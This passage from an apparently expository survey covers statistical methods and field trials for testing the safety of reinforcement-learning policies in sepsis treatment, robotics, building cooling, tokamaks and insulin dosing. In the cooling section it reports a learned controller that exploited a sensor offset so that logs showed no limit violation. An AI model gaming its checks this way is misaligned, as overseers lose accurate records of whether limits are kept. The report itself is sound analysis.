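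External validation is the study's main strength. Doctors in the Boston data gave vasopressin to nearly half of the patients, while those in the other two external datasets gave it to less than a quarter. A policy that only relied on a quirk of the California records would probably have failed elsewhere. But if doctors everywhere respond to signs of illness that no database records, the same false association can appear in every dataset, and validation in other hospitals doesn't remove that shared bias.

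Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong such a confounder would have to be and got an E-value of 1.46. This means that an unrecorded factor could fully explain the result if, after adjustment for everything recorded, it raised both the chance of matching the policy and the chance of survival by a factor of 1.46. By the same formula, a factor of about 1.27 would make the result statistically insignificant. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), a group of clinicians and other researchers, note in their critique *ABC'S of AI* that the study's data omitted antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Any of these could plausibly have an effect that large.

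The researchers also looked for associations that shouldn't exist, such as one between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered block of time. They found no significant association, but the odds ratio was 1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44. That estimate is nearly as far from 1 as the main result, but in the opposite direction, so the test could have missed a substantial bias.

The result was also no longer significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour blocks or weighted every part of the reward equally. Murray and colleagues object to the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Over a long stay, enough small reductions could outweigh a death. They also consider the study's simple rules too weak a comparison. One rule, for example, required a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, whereas they suggest 0.25.

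The main text doesn't give an effective sample size, so it doesn't show how many patients determined the 31-point difference. It does report 338 cases in which doctors started vasopressin in the same hour the policy would have, at most about 4% of the 8,884 external patients for whom the policy recommended the drug. Partial matches can still inform the hourly analysis, but a method that needs whole stays to match would have relatively few stays to use.

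Evidence from randomized trials suggests a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Those trials didn't test the OVISS policy, and better timing might increase the benefit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues agree that bedside use requires randomized trials.

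A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho will test part of the question. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes how each hospital alternates between two thresholds for starting vasopressin, which are doses of other vasopressors equivalent to 0.1 and 0.4 on the norepinephrine scale. The trial compares these fixed thresholds rather than testing the learned policy, but its random assignment protects against the confounders that OVISS could not measure.

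### Policies close to current practice

Defenders of off-policy evaluation can reply that nobody should expect to evaluate a radically new treatment from a log. Gottesman and colleagues themselves advise researchers to consider only actions that doctors have taken and policies similar to the doctors' own. Because doctors' decisions vary, a system that learned which ones worked best could help other doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

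The mathematics supports this defense if the target policy, like the doctors, varies its actions. Suppose doctors use the less common of two treatments for 10% of decisions, and a new policy would use it for 20%. The ratio is 2 for each use of that treatment and 0.89 for each use of the other. The average squared ratio is 1.11, so after 13 independent decisions the stricter effective sample size is the number of patients divided by about 3.9 ($1.11^{13}$).

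The table applies this to 3,855 patients with 21% mortality. It assumes that mortality falls by half a percentage point for every ten-point increase in use of the less common treatment. The standard errors are approximate and assume that outcomes are unrelated to the weights.

| Use under the new policy | Effective sample size | Fall in mortality, in percentage points | Standard error of the estimated fall |
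|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2,700 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 980 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 32 | 1.0 | 7.1 |

A small policy change leaves plenty of data for evaluation, but its benefit is also small. None of the three improvements is as large as its standard error. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the improvement would take about 45,000 patients for the smallest improvement and about 78,000 for the middle one. Larger databases can therefore help with small changes, but for the largest change in the table, even ten times as many patients would leave a standard error of more than two percentage points.

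Choosing a new policy that stays close to current practice doesn't remove confounding. The bias may shrink as the two policies become more similar, but so does the benefit the analyst is trying to detect.

The policy also has to vary its actions in the way the calculation assumes. Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing doctors several recommendations, each with a confidence level, and letting them choose. This would give more patients non-zero weights. But the policy that patients experience would then include the doctors' choices, and nobody knows how likely each choice is before the system is in use.

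OVISS changes the timing of vasopressin only modestly. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that guidelines suggest adding the drug at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.25 to 0.50 and that an earlier trial started it at a median of 0.16, so the policy's median of 0.20 is within the range that doctors have tried. Giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients is a much bigger change, and the records contain less evidence about the additional patients because doctors usually chose not to give it to them.

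A hospital could move further from its old policy in small steps, recording the results of each change and using them to judge the next. Each step would expose real patients to a policy whose rare harms are still unknown. If 980 equally weighted patients had no severe complications, the rule of three would show only that the complication rate was below about 0.3%. With the 25 patients in the sepsis test, the limit would be about 12%.

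## Combining small real samples with simulation

Several recent methods run most tests in simulation and use a small real sample as a check. The best of them are designed to stay valid however inaccurate the simulator is, so a better simulator only reduces the number of real runs they need.

### Correcting a simulator with paired runs

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The developers also recreate 50 real situations in the simulator and run the policy once in each real situation and once in its simulated copy. It succeeds 44 times in the simulator and 39 times on the robot. The simulator overstates the success rate by five runs in 50, or ten percentage points, so the corrected rate is 80%.

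Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the simulated and real scores in pair $i$, and let $x'_j$ be the score in extra simulated run $j$. With $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulated runs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x'_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-x_i).$$

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The second term removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. But the pairs and the extra runs must come from the same mix of situations. If all the runs are independent, the variance is

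$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\sigma_{x}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{y-x}^2}{n},$$

compared with $\sigma_y^2/n$ for $n$ real runs alone. Simulated runs are cheap, so developers can make the first term negligible. The method then saves real trials if the differences vary less than the real scores do. Since $\sigma_{y-x}^2=\sigma_y^2+\sigma_x^2-2r\sigma_x\sigma_y$, this requires

$$r>\frac{\sigma_x}{2\sigma_y},$$

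where $r$ is the correlation between paired scores. If the simulated and real scores are equally variable, $r$ must be above 0.5. This is harder to achieve than the high correlations in studies that rank policies, because the simulator has to predict how individual runs of a single policy will turn out.

A safety test may score each run 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, the variance of the real scores is roughly the failure rate, and the variance of the differences between real and simulated scores is roughly the share of runs in which the simulator and the robot disagree. Simulation therefore saves real trials only if disagreements are rarer than failures. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, the simulator has to predict more than 99.9% of outcomes correctly. A simulator that always predicts success disagrees with the robot exactly as often as the robot fails,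 so it saves no real trials.

### The 2025 robot study

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this method on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to make a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They used over 2,100 other objects from an online collection for the extra simulated runs. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit for grasping the object.

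The researchers tested two policies. One had learned from 200 demonstrations to pick up a tomato, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects. To make the pairs match more closely, they used the same random seed in both versions and averaged the simulated score over 20 starting positions near each real one.

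The table gives results for 60 pairs. The largest possible saving comes from the variance formula, with unlimited simulation.

| Test | Correlation of pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Largest possible saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 48% | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | 35% | Over 20% |
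| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated runs narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The improvement was smaller than the formula allows, probably because the intervals are valid for small samples and make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Such intervals widen with the possible range of the values, and a difference between two scores can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

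Badithela and colleagues also tested an alternative method from self-driving car research that sometimes gave narrower intervals. But on artificial data with a known average, its intervals missed that average too often as the amount of simulated data grew.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. In the three easier positions, π0 had an average real score of 0.983, and the simulator couldn't predict the few runs that went wrong. A policy close to release should also have few failures, so developers would most want simulation to help in cases like this.

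The extra simulated objects may also have been harder to pick up than the real ones. In the test with four starting positions, π0's simulated score averaged 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones, so the corrected estimate is about 0.78, below the real average of 0.825. The method can correct for an inaccurate simulator, but not for extra objects that differ in mix from the real ones. The researchers acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they treated their 120 objects as an approximation of the real distribution.

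### Adding synthetic trajectories to a log

Paired runs require trying the new policy on the real system, which a hospital may be unable to do. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, adapt the same correction to off-policy evaluation, where the real data come from the old policy. They split the log in half and use one half to train a generative model, which produces synthetic trajectories. The model simulates the target policy many times, and the other half of the log corrects the result:

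$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}J(\tilde\tau_j)+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w_iJ(\tau_i)-\bar J_i\big).$$

Here $J$ is the total reward or cost of a trajectory, $\tilde\tau_j$ is a synthetic trajectory, and $\tau_i$ is one of the $m$ real trajectories in the second half of the log. The multi-step importance weight $w_i$ adjusts for the difference between the policies. $\bar J_i$ is the average of $J$ over several synthetic trajectories that start from the same state as patient $i$. The researchers then swap the two halves, repeat the calculation and average the two estimates.

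The synthetic data can correct for differences between patients at the start of treatment, but not for the noise that the weights add. Suppose half of the patients start with a 7% risk of death and half with a 35% risk, so 21% die overall. Suppose also that the average squared weight is 3.9, as in the earlier example of a small policy change over 13 decisions. If outcomes are unrelated to the weights, the weighted outcomes have a variance of about 0.775, and a perfect generative model would reduce it by only 0.02, or about 2.5%. The gain is larger when the two policies are more alike and the starting state explains more of the outcome.

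A second method in *PERRY* gives an interval for patients who start in a particular state. It pairs each real trajectory with synthetic ones from the same starting state and compares their results. Both trajectories in a pair follow the old policy, so both need reweighting. For a stay with 13 decisions, this means multiplying 26 ratios instead of 13. Few pairs match a given patient exactly, so the method pools similar ones, which makes the interval slightly less reliable than its nominal confidence level.

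Mandyam and colleagues tested the methods in simulators of inventory management, robotics and healthcare, and on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. They report that the intervals consistently covered the true values and were at least as narrow as those from valid methods that use only real data.

The guarantee for the average over all patients is weaker than the one for paired robot runs, because it holds only as the amounts of real and synthetic data grow without limit. It also requires the old policy to have some chance of taking every action the new one would take. The researchers sometimes cap the weights at the square root of the number of trajectories, which causes a bias their theory doesn't account for. For a log of 3,855 patients, the cap is about 62. If doctors had a 70% chance of choosing the new policy's action at each of 13 decisions, a patient whose treatment matched throughout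 would have a weight of 103, which the cap would reduce by 40%.

### Testing a candidate before it acts

Developers often need to decide whether to replace the current policy with a new candidate. In 2015 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence policy improvement for this decision. The method reweights the current policy's trajectories to calculate a cautious lower bound on the candidate's performance, and deploys the candidate only if the bound passes a threshold, a check they called a safety test.

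Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that the original test needs a fixed amount of data and that its error probability applies to each test separately. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate, 20 independent tests of unsafe candidates have a 64% chance of passing at least one. Their method, Dejavu, addresses both problems and trains its candidates in simulation.

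1. Start with a policy known to be safe on the real system, and record its trajectories.
2. Train a candidate in simulation, with a penalty for departing from the current policy, and then freeze it.
3. Reweight the real trajectories to estimate the candidate's safety cost.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected total cost.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound is no higher than the cost limit. Otherwise, collect more trajectories from the current policy or reject the candidate.

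A deployed candidate becomes the current policy, and the process starts again. A poor simulator wastes real data by producing more candidates that fail the test, but it doesn't make the test less strict.

For each real trajectory, Dejavu calculates

$$X=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\min(w_t,w_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the product of the importance ratios up to that step. The cap $w_{\max}$ gives $X$ a known maximum, without which no bound would be possible. If no weight exceeds the cap, the average of $X$ equals the candidate's expected cost over the recorded steps. Dejavu adds the largest possible cost after those steps.

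The upper bound comes from an imaginary series of bets. Let $Y$ be $X$ divided by its maximum. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the claim that the average of $Y$ is at least $m$. The gambler chooses a stake $\lambda$ before each trajectory and multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda(m-Y)$ after it, so the capital grows when costs are low. If the claim is true, the capital can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The tester can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level if the capital reaches 20.

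Because the guarantee covers the whole series of bets, the developer can check after every batch of data and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary test, repeated checks would increase the chance of passing an unsafe candidate.

### How many real trajectories the test needs

Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound on the average number of trajectories before a candidate passes:

$$\mathbb{E}[n]\ \ge\ 2\ln\frac1\alpha\ \max\!\left(\frac1\kappa\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\Big),\ \frac{\Gamma}{s}\right).$$

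The adjusted limit is the cost limit minus the allowance for cost beyond the recorded steps. The safety margin $s$ is the adjusted limit minus the average of $X$, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $X$, and $\Gamma$ is the distance from the adjusted limit to the maximum of $X$. The factor $\kappa$ is close to 1 when the limit is a small part of the range.

Suppose the candidate never incurs a safety cost and the range of $X$ is 100 times the limit. The safety margin then equals the limit, so the range is 100 times the margin. At a 5% error level, the minimum is about $2\times3.0\times100$, or 600 trajectories. The rule of three, extended to costs, would require about 300 trajectories without a safety cost. Dejavu needs twice as many because it limits the stake to half the largest possible value, so that a single costly trajectory can't wipe out the capital.

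If the costs vary, the variance term can matter more. With the same range and a standard deviation 20 times the margin, the minimum rises to about 2,400 trajectories. The penalty for departing from the current policy reduces this number by keeping the weights close to 1, but it also limits each new policy to a small improvement on the last.

### Dividing the permitted error

Dejavu divides a fixed total error probability among an unlimited series of tests. Half of the total goes to candidates tested against the first policy, a sixth to those tested against its first replacement, a twelfth to the next group, and so on. The share for group $i$, counting from zero, is $1/((i+1)(i+2))$, and these shares never add up to more than 1, however many groups there are. Dejavu divides each share again among all the tests the group might need.

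When a candidate passes, the error probability assigned to its test carries over to the next group. This is valid because a safe candidate can't have caused a false pass. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and the calculation counts only the first such failure. During a long run of successes, the level of each test settles at about 65% of the total instead of shrinking to zero.

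A stricter level $\alpha$ requires fairly little extra data, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the minimum number of trajectories by about 2.5.

Dejavu's test can reuse real trajectories after rejecting a candidate, but developers must not use the current policy's real data, or its test results, to train or choose the next candidate. If a team uses the logs to repair the simulator after a candidate fails, it cannot use the repaired simulator to produce candidates until a new policy is in place.

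### Dejavu's experiments

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, two of them from CRAX, with 20 random seeds each. Their "production" environment, where policies are deployed, was a second simulator with different settings. They deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

| | Running under a speed limit | Reaching goals among hazards | Crossing an icy lake |
|---|---|---|---|
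| Safety cost of 1 for | Each step above 3.21 m/s | Each step in a hazard or by a wall | Each visit to an icy tile |
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Main difference in production | Motors 10–30% stronger | Motors 10–30% stronger, with a one-step delay | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% |
| Production budget, in steps | 10 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Average used by Dejavu | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
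| Average share of weight kept after the cap | 80% | 92% | 98% |

Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% chance that any deployed policy would be unsafe, including a 2.5% chance that the starting policy already was. They report that Dejavu met this requirement on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement was also safe but barely improved on its starting policy. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

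Twenty seeds are too few to confirm a 10% limit, since even 20 safe runs would leave an upper bound of about 14%.

The data requirement is also high for such simple tasks. In the running task, the largest possible value of $X$ is about 272, compared with a cost limit of 5. In the first test, which has an error level of about 1.9%, a candidate with no safety cost would need an average of at least 425 trajectories, each 1,000 steps long. One with an expected cost of 3 would need more than 1,000 trajectories, about the most the researchers allowed per test.

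A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the cap on the weights never takes effect, but it did. Without the cap, the weights average exactly 1. In the running task, they averaged 0.80 after capping, so the test ignored some of the candidate's possible cost. If the loss were the same at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the cost limit. The real error was probably much smaller, since the loss can only grow during a run and early steps count more. The researchers also measured the deployed policies' costs separately. But the proof doesn't cover these runs, so their good results are experimental evidence rather than a guarantee.

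### Pessimism in training

SPiDR, which Yarden As and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains policies to be cautious instead of testing each finished policy. It trains the policy in several versions of the simulator, for example with motors of different strengths, and adds a penalty to the safety cost wherever the versions predict different outcomes. The policy learns to avoid situations that the simulator may model incorrectly. This method needs no real trajectories, so developers can use it before any policy has run on the real system.

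SPiDR's guarantee holds only if the real system falls within the range of versions the designers chose. In Dejavu's experiments, SPiDR trained with motors up to 40% stronger than standard, a range that included every production value. It stayed safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than Dejavu.

The comparison lists SPiDR as using no production data, but this omits the data used for tuning. The researchers set the size of the penalty by trying four or five values on each task, with three production seeds per value, and choosing among those with the fewest unsafe deployments. On a real machine, those trials would have exposed people to the policies that failed. Dejavu used one setting for the cap and one for the penalty on all three tasks, both chosen on a separate benchmark.

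The two methods could work together. SPiDR could train the candidates, and Dejavu could decide whether to deploy them.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, instead use a small trusted sample to check the data that a policy learns from. A model first learns from pairs of short clips, each pair labeled only with which clip is safer. It then scores every trajectory in a log. The researchers pick 200 trajectories at random, label each as over or under the cost limit, and use the labels to decide how many of the best-scoring trajectories to keep. A policy then learns to copy the trajectories they keep.

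The certificate requires that at most 25% of the kept trajectories are unsafe, and the method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a set that breaks this rule. It first tests the top 15% by score, which contains about 30 of the 200 labeled trajectories. By a binomial calculation, the set passes if no more than four of the 30 are unsafe. If the set fails, the method issues no certificate. With a 5% limit, the set wouldn't pass even if all 30 were labeled safe, and in the experiments the method issued no certificate for any task at that level.

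Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 tasks from DSRL, using labels from the benchmark's cost function rather than from people. The policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 tasks, but only four tasks received a certificate. The certified data also helped CDT, the sequence model that had performed poorly on safety in earlier tests. When trained on the full data, CDT exceeded the limit by nearly 50% on both certified navigation tasks. When trained on certified selections from the four tasks, it stayed within the limit in all 36 runs.

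Certifying the data does not guarantee that a policy trained on it will be safe. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy that copied them had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. The 10% error probability can also be misleading because it covers all trials, including those in which the method issues no certificate. On one task, the method issued a certificate in less than 1% of repeated trials, so its overall error rate was well below 10%, even though every certificate was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting how often the method would certify a given dataset.

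They also calculated bounds on the cost of the finished policies, and 10 of the 15 tasks passed with every seed. But they had to run the policies first to calculate those bounds.

### What the guarantees assume

Dejavu assumes that its trajectories are independent and that the real system doesn't change. Repeated nights from the same patient break the first assumption. A power plant may run for years without restarting, so its log can't be divided into independent runs. Its pumps also wear out, so last year's data describe a slightly different machine. Tangri and Calliess list both problems as future work.

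Dejavu also needs the current policy's exact action probabilities. If analysts have to estimate them, as they do when doctors make the decisions, the proof doesn't account for estimation errors.

The bounds also depend on the largest possible cost. If the designers set it too low, the calculation leaves out any harm above it. The calculation also leaves out any type of harm that nobody records.

### Hazards missing from the real data

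None of these methods can detect a hazard that is missing from both the simulator and the real sample. Suppose a robot meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 runs and causes an injury every time, but the simulator doesn't include that situation. Sixty paired runs have a 94% chance of missing it too. The real and simulated results then agree, so there is nothing to correct, and the estimated injury rate is zero. A valid confidence interval still extends to about 5%, but the 60 real runs alone would give the same upper limit.

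Synthetic trajectories can make the result look more certain than it is. If a log contains no injuries, a generative model trained on it may not produce any either. Every recorded and synthetic cost would then be zero, so the estimated variance would also be zero, and the confidence interval in *PERRY* for the average cost would shrink to a single point at zero.

Dejavu allows for costs it hasn't observed, but its cap on the importance weights can make its upper bound too low. Suppose a car meets a dangerous situation once in 1,000 runs. The current policy brakes 99% of the time, while the candidate never brakes and always crashes, so its true crash rate is one in 1,000 runs. The current policy meets the danger without braking in only one run in 100,000. The correct importance weight for that run is 100, which Dejavu's experimental settings would cap at about 2.7. After 100,000 recorded runs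 without a crash, the upper bound at the 5% level would be about one crash in 6,100 runs, a sixth of the candidate's true rate. The average weight after capping would still be 99.9% of its proper value, so the usual check would barely reveal the problem.

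## Trials on real systems and records from public use

Running a policy on the real system can reveal hazards that no simulator or log contains. It can also hurt someone or break something, so researchers keep these trials short and let a person or an older controller take over.

### Cooling two sites

Large buildings are a fairly low-risk place to start, because a bad decision usually wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. One was at a plant that chilled water for several university buildings, and the other was in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the policy chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, to minimize energy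 use.

The policy had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. It could always obey the limits on actions, but had to predict whether an action would break a limit on a reading. Ten neural networks made these predictions for up to 100,000 possible actions at a time. The software discarded any action whose predicted reading broke a limit after adding a margin that grew with the disagreement among the networks.

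The plant's existing rule-based controller ran by default, and the learned policy could act only after an operator flipped a switch. The system automatically returned control to the rule-based controller if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the policy off, after which Trane had to turn it back on by hand.

The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned policy used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Because the date determined which controller ran, this comparison largely avoids the confounding that affects hospital records. The automatic fallback could still bias the results somewhat, since it probably took over during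 harder hours than average.

The policy broke the limits on sensor readings about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were too strict, and both controllers broke them until the researchers and Trane revised the limits. The building managers had never had to write down their limits as exact inequalities, so working out what counted as a violation was part of the trial.

A faulty sensor can also hide a violation. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, because the supply sensor would then read 45°F, the limit. This saved energy if the supply sensor was right, but if the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was 2°F too warm and the log recorded no violation.

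The trials also showed the coverage problem in practice. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of logs from the old controller, which always made the same choice in the same situation and never changed many of the settings. A model trained on these logs could predict energy use well without using the actions. To detect this, the researchers wrote a few dozen tests based on known relationships, such as the extra energy used by running two chillers when one is enough. They eventually trained only on data from the learned policy, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

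The learned policy produced more informative data because it explored on 5% of its decisions, or about 14 times in a full day. But it explored only among actions it predicted would be safe, so its log still has few examples of dangerous actions.

The energy savings came from a series of policies, because the software retrained its model every day and the engineers fixed faults along the way. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment also has the least spare capacity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

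### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas hot enough for its atoms to lose their electrons. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce power from nuclear fusion. Each experiment, called a discharge, usually lasts seconds. A failure can damage the machine but doesn't normally endanger anyone.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies in a simulator and then ran them unchanged on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. Each policy controlled 19 magnetic coils and made 10,000 decisions a second. A conventional controller formed the plasma, and the learned policy took over at a preset time for about a second or less.

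In the basic test, the policy kept the average error to 0.62 kiloamps for the plasma's current and 0.75 cm for its boundary, below the 5 kiloamps and 2 cm the researchers had considered acceptable. Other policies produced more difficult shapes, including two separate plasmas held for a fifth of a second. These demonstrations of control are impressive, but because they differ from one another, they don't give a failure rate for any one policy.

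Most of the protection came from training, where the simulation ended with a large penalty whenever a policy broke an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. The same method kept policies away from conditions the simulator was known to model badly. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's past experiments but doubted that the data were varied enough, and few or no data existed for new plasma shapes.

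*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) dealt more directly with failure. It tested a policy meant to prevent a magnetic instability that often ends in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. The policy adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of the beams that heat it. Training rewarded higher pressure but penalized the policy if the predicted likelihood of instability rose above a threshold. The researchers trained versions with different thresholds and ran them on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.

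| Controller | Result in one discharge |
|---|---|
| Conventional, high pressure | Instability at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| Conventional, lower pressure | Stable |
| Learned, threshold 0.2 | Stable at first, then a large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| Learned, threshold 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, threshold 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |

Of the learned policies, only the most cautious failed, partly because of a safeguard. The prediction model gave about 300 milliseconds' warning, but the policy couldn't reduce the beam power because the power was already at the minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma from falling back into a less efficient state. The researchers hadn't included that minimum in training, so the policy hadn't learned to keep the power far enough above it to allow a reduction.

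This finding from a single discharge is useful because a developer can add the minimum to the training environment and repeat the test. However, with one failure in three discharges, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 1% to 91%, even if we treat the three versions as one policy.

Later work has extended the approach to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how to fit a learned controller into DIII-D's existing control system. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a policy control the plasma's height during parts of more than ten discharges on a Chinese machine, and the plasma stayed stable during those periods. In seven discharges the researchers chose as representative, the average error was usually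 between 1 and 5 mm, similar to that of the standard controller, and the policy placed less demand on the coil.

With no failures in ten such periods, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate per period is about 26%. The standard controller's record isn't directly comparable because it covers whole discharges. In an earlier series, 95 of 251 discharges (38%) ended in disruption, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions.

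Those 95 disruptions make research tokamaks an unusual source of safety data, because the machines fail often, survive most failures and record what happened. Xing and colleagues also cite databases with thousands of disruptions from JET, a large European tokamak. But Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger machine under construction in France. Its operators will therefore have to rely heavily on records of failures on smaller machines, which may behave differently.

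Simulated tests remain far larger than real ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) tested one policy on 1,024 simulated plasma start-ups for EAST, another Chinese tokamak. The policy formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of runs and still had it at the end in 58%. Results were much worse at high currents, where the researchers suspect that some targets were impossible to reach. The simulated runs included enough failures to show where the policy has trouble in the simulator, while the trial on EXL-50U had just over ten discharges.

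### Insulin for hospital patients

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned insulin-dosing policy on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes at a Shanghai hospital in 2022. The researchers first used records from 12,981 hospital patients to train a model of how glucose changes with treatment. They then trained the policy by having it interact with that model, penalizing it for departing from the doses doctors had given.

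The researchers introduced the system in stages. On the records of 40 past patients, its doses matched an expert panel's more closely than junior doctors' doses did, but less closely than senior doctors' did. Specialists then reviewed its recommendations on the ward. In the trial itself, each patient was treated for up to five days based on the system's recommendations.

The trial had extensive safeguards. A doctor confirmed the insulin plan twice a day and could reject any recommendation. The trial excluded, among others, people who were pregnant, had surgery planned or had certain diabetic emergencies. Patients ate standard meals at regular times, and the hospital scheduled no physical activity for them.

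Between the first and last 24 hours of treatment, mean glucose from finger-prick tests fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below 70 hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below about 40 mg/dL or an episode that required help from another person. With 16 patients, the 95% upper bound on each patient's risk of severe hypoglycaemia over a similar stay is about 17%.

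The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that the policy did better than doctors would have. In calculating the sample size, the researchers assumed that ordinary adjustments by clinicians would lower mean glucose by about 45 mg/dL from a similar starting point, which is the same as the fall they observed. Regular hospital meals may also have contributed to that fall.

Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations, so the effects of the other 9.8% are unknown, and some of those may have been the most dangerous. Suppose one recommendation in 100 would cause severe low blood sugar, and doctors catch 95% of these. With two recommendations a day for five days, 16 patients would receive at most 160. On average, 1.6 of these would be dangerous and 0.08 would get past the doctors, so the trial would have about a 92% chance of recording no severe low blood sugar from this cause.

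That protection could weaken as doctors get used to the system. In the earlier review on the ward, the adoption rate rose to 77.5% when doctors assessed recommendations again after using the system for at least two weeks. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. The increase is welcome if the recommendations are sound, but doctors who expect good recommendations may also check them less carefully.

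### Learning on real robots

The plasma and insulin policies had finished learning before the trials began. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) studied policies that keep learning on the robot. It reports more than 100 training runs with a robot arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot that follows joystick commands, and a remote-controlled race car that has to park.

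The policies first trained in simulation, where they could do all three tasks. On the real machines, the arm found the cube but often failed to grasp it, and the car tended to overshoot its parking place. For the four-legged robot, one policy had trained in 128 varied copies of the simulation and another in 8,192. They performed about equally well in simulation, but the policy with less varied training was noticeably less stable on the real robot.

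Further training with common default settings could make a policy worse. Training uses a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward each action will lead to. A critic trained in simulation makes errors on the real robot, and the policy shifts toward actions whose reward the critic overestimates. Those actions lead to unfamiliar states, where the critic is even less accurate, so performance can continue to fall.

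To prevent this, As and colleagues kept earlier data in the training mix and gradually replaced it with new data, or ran the original policy unchanged for a while before training began. They also updated the policy only once for every 20 updates of the critic, and in smaller steps. With these changes, the arm succeeded on nearly every attempt after about ten minutes of training.

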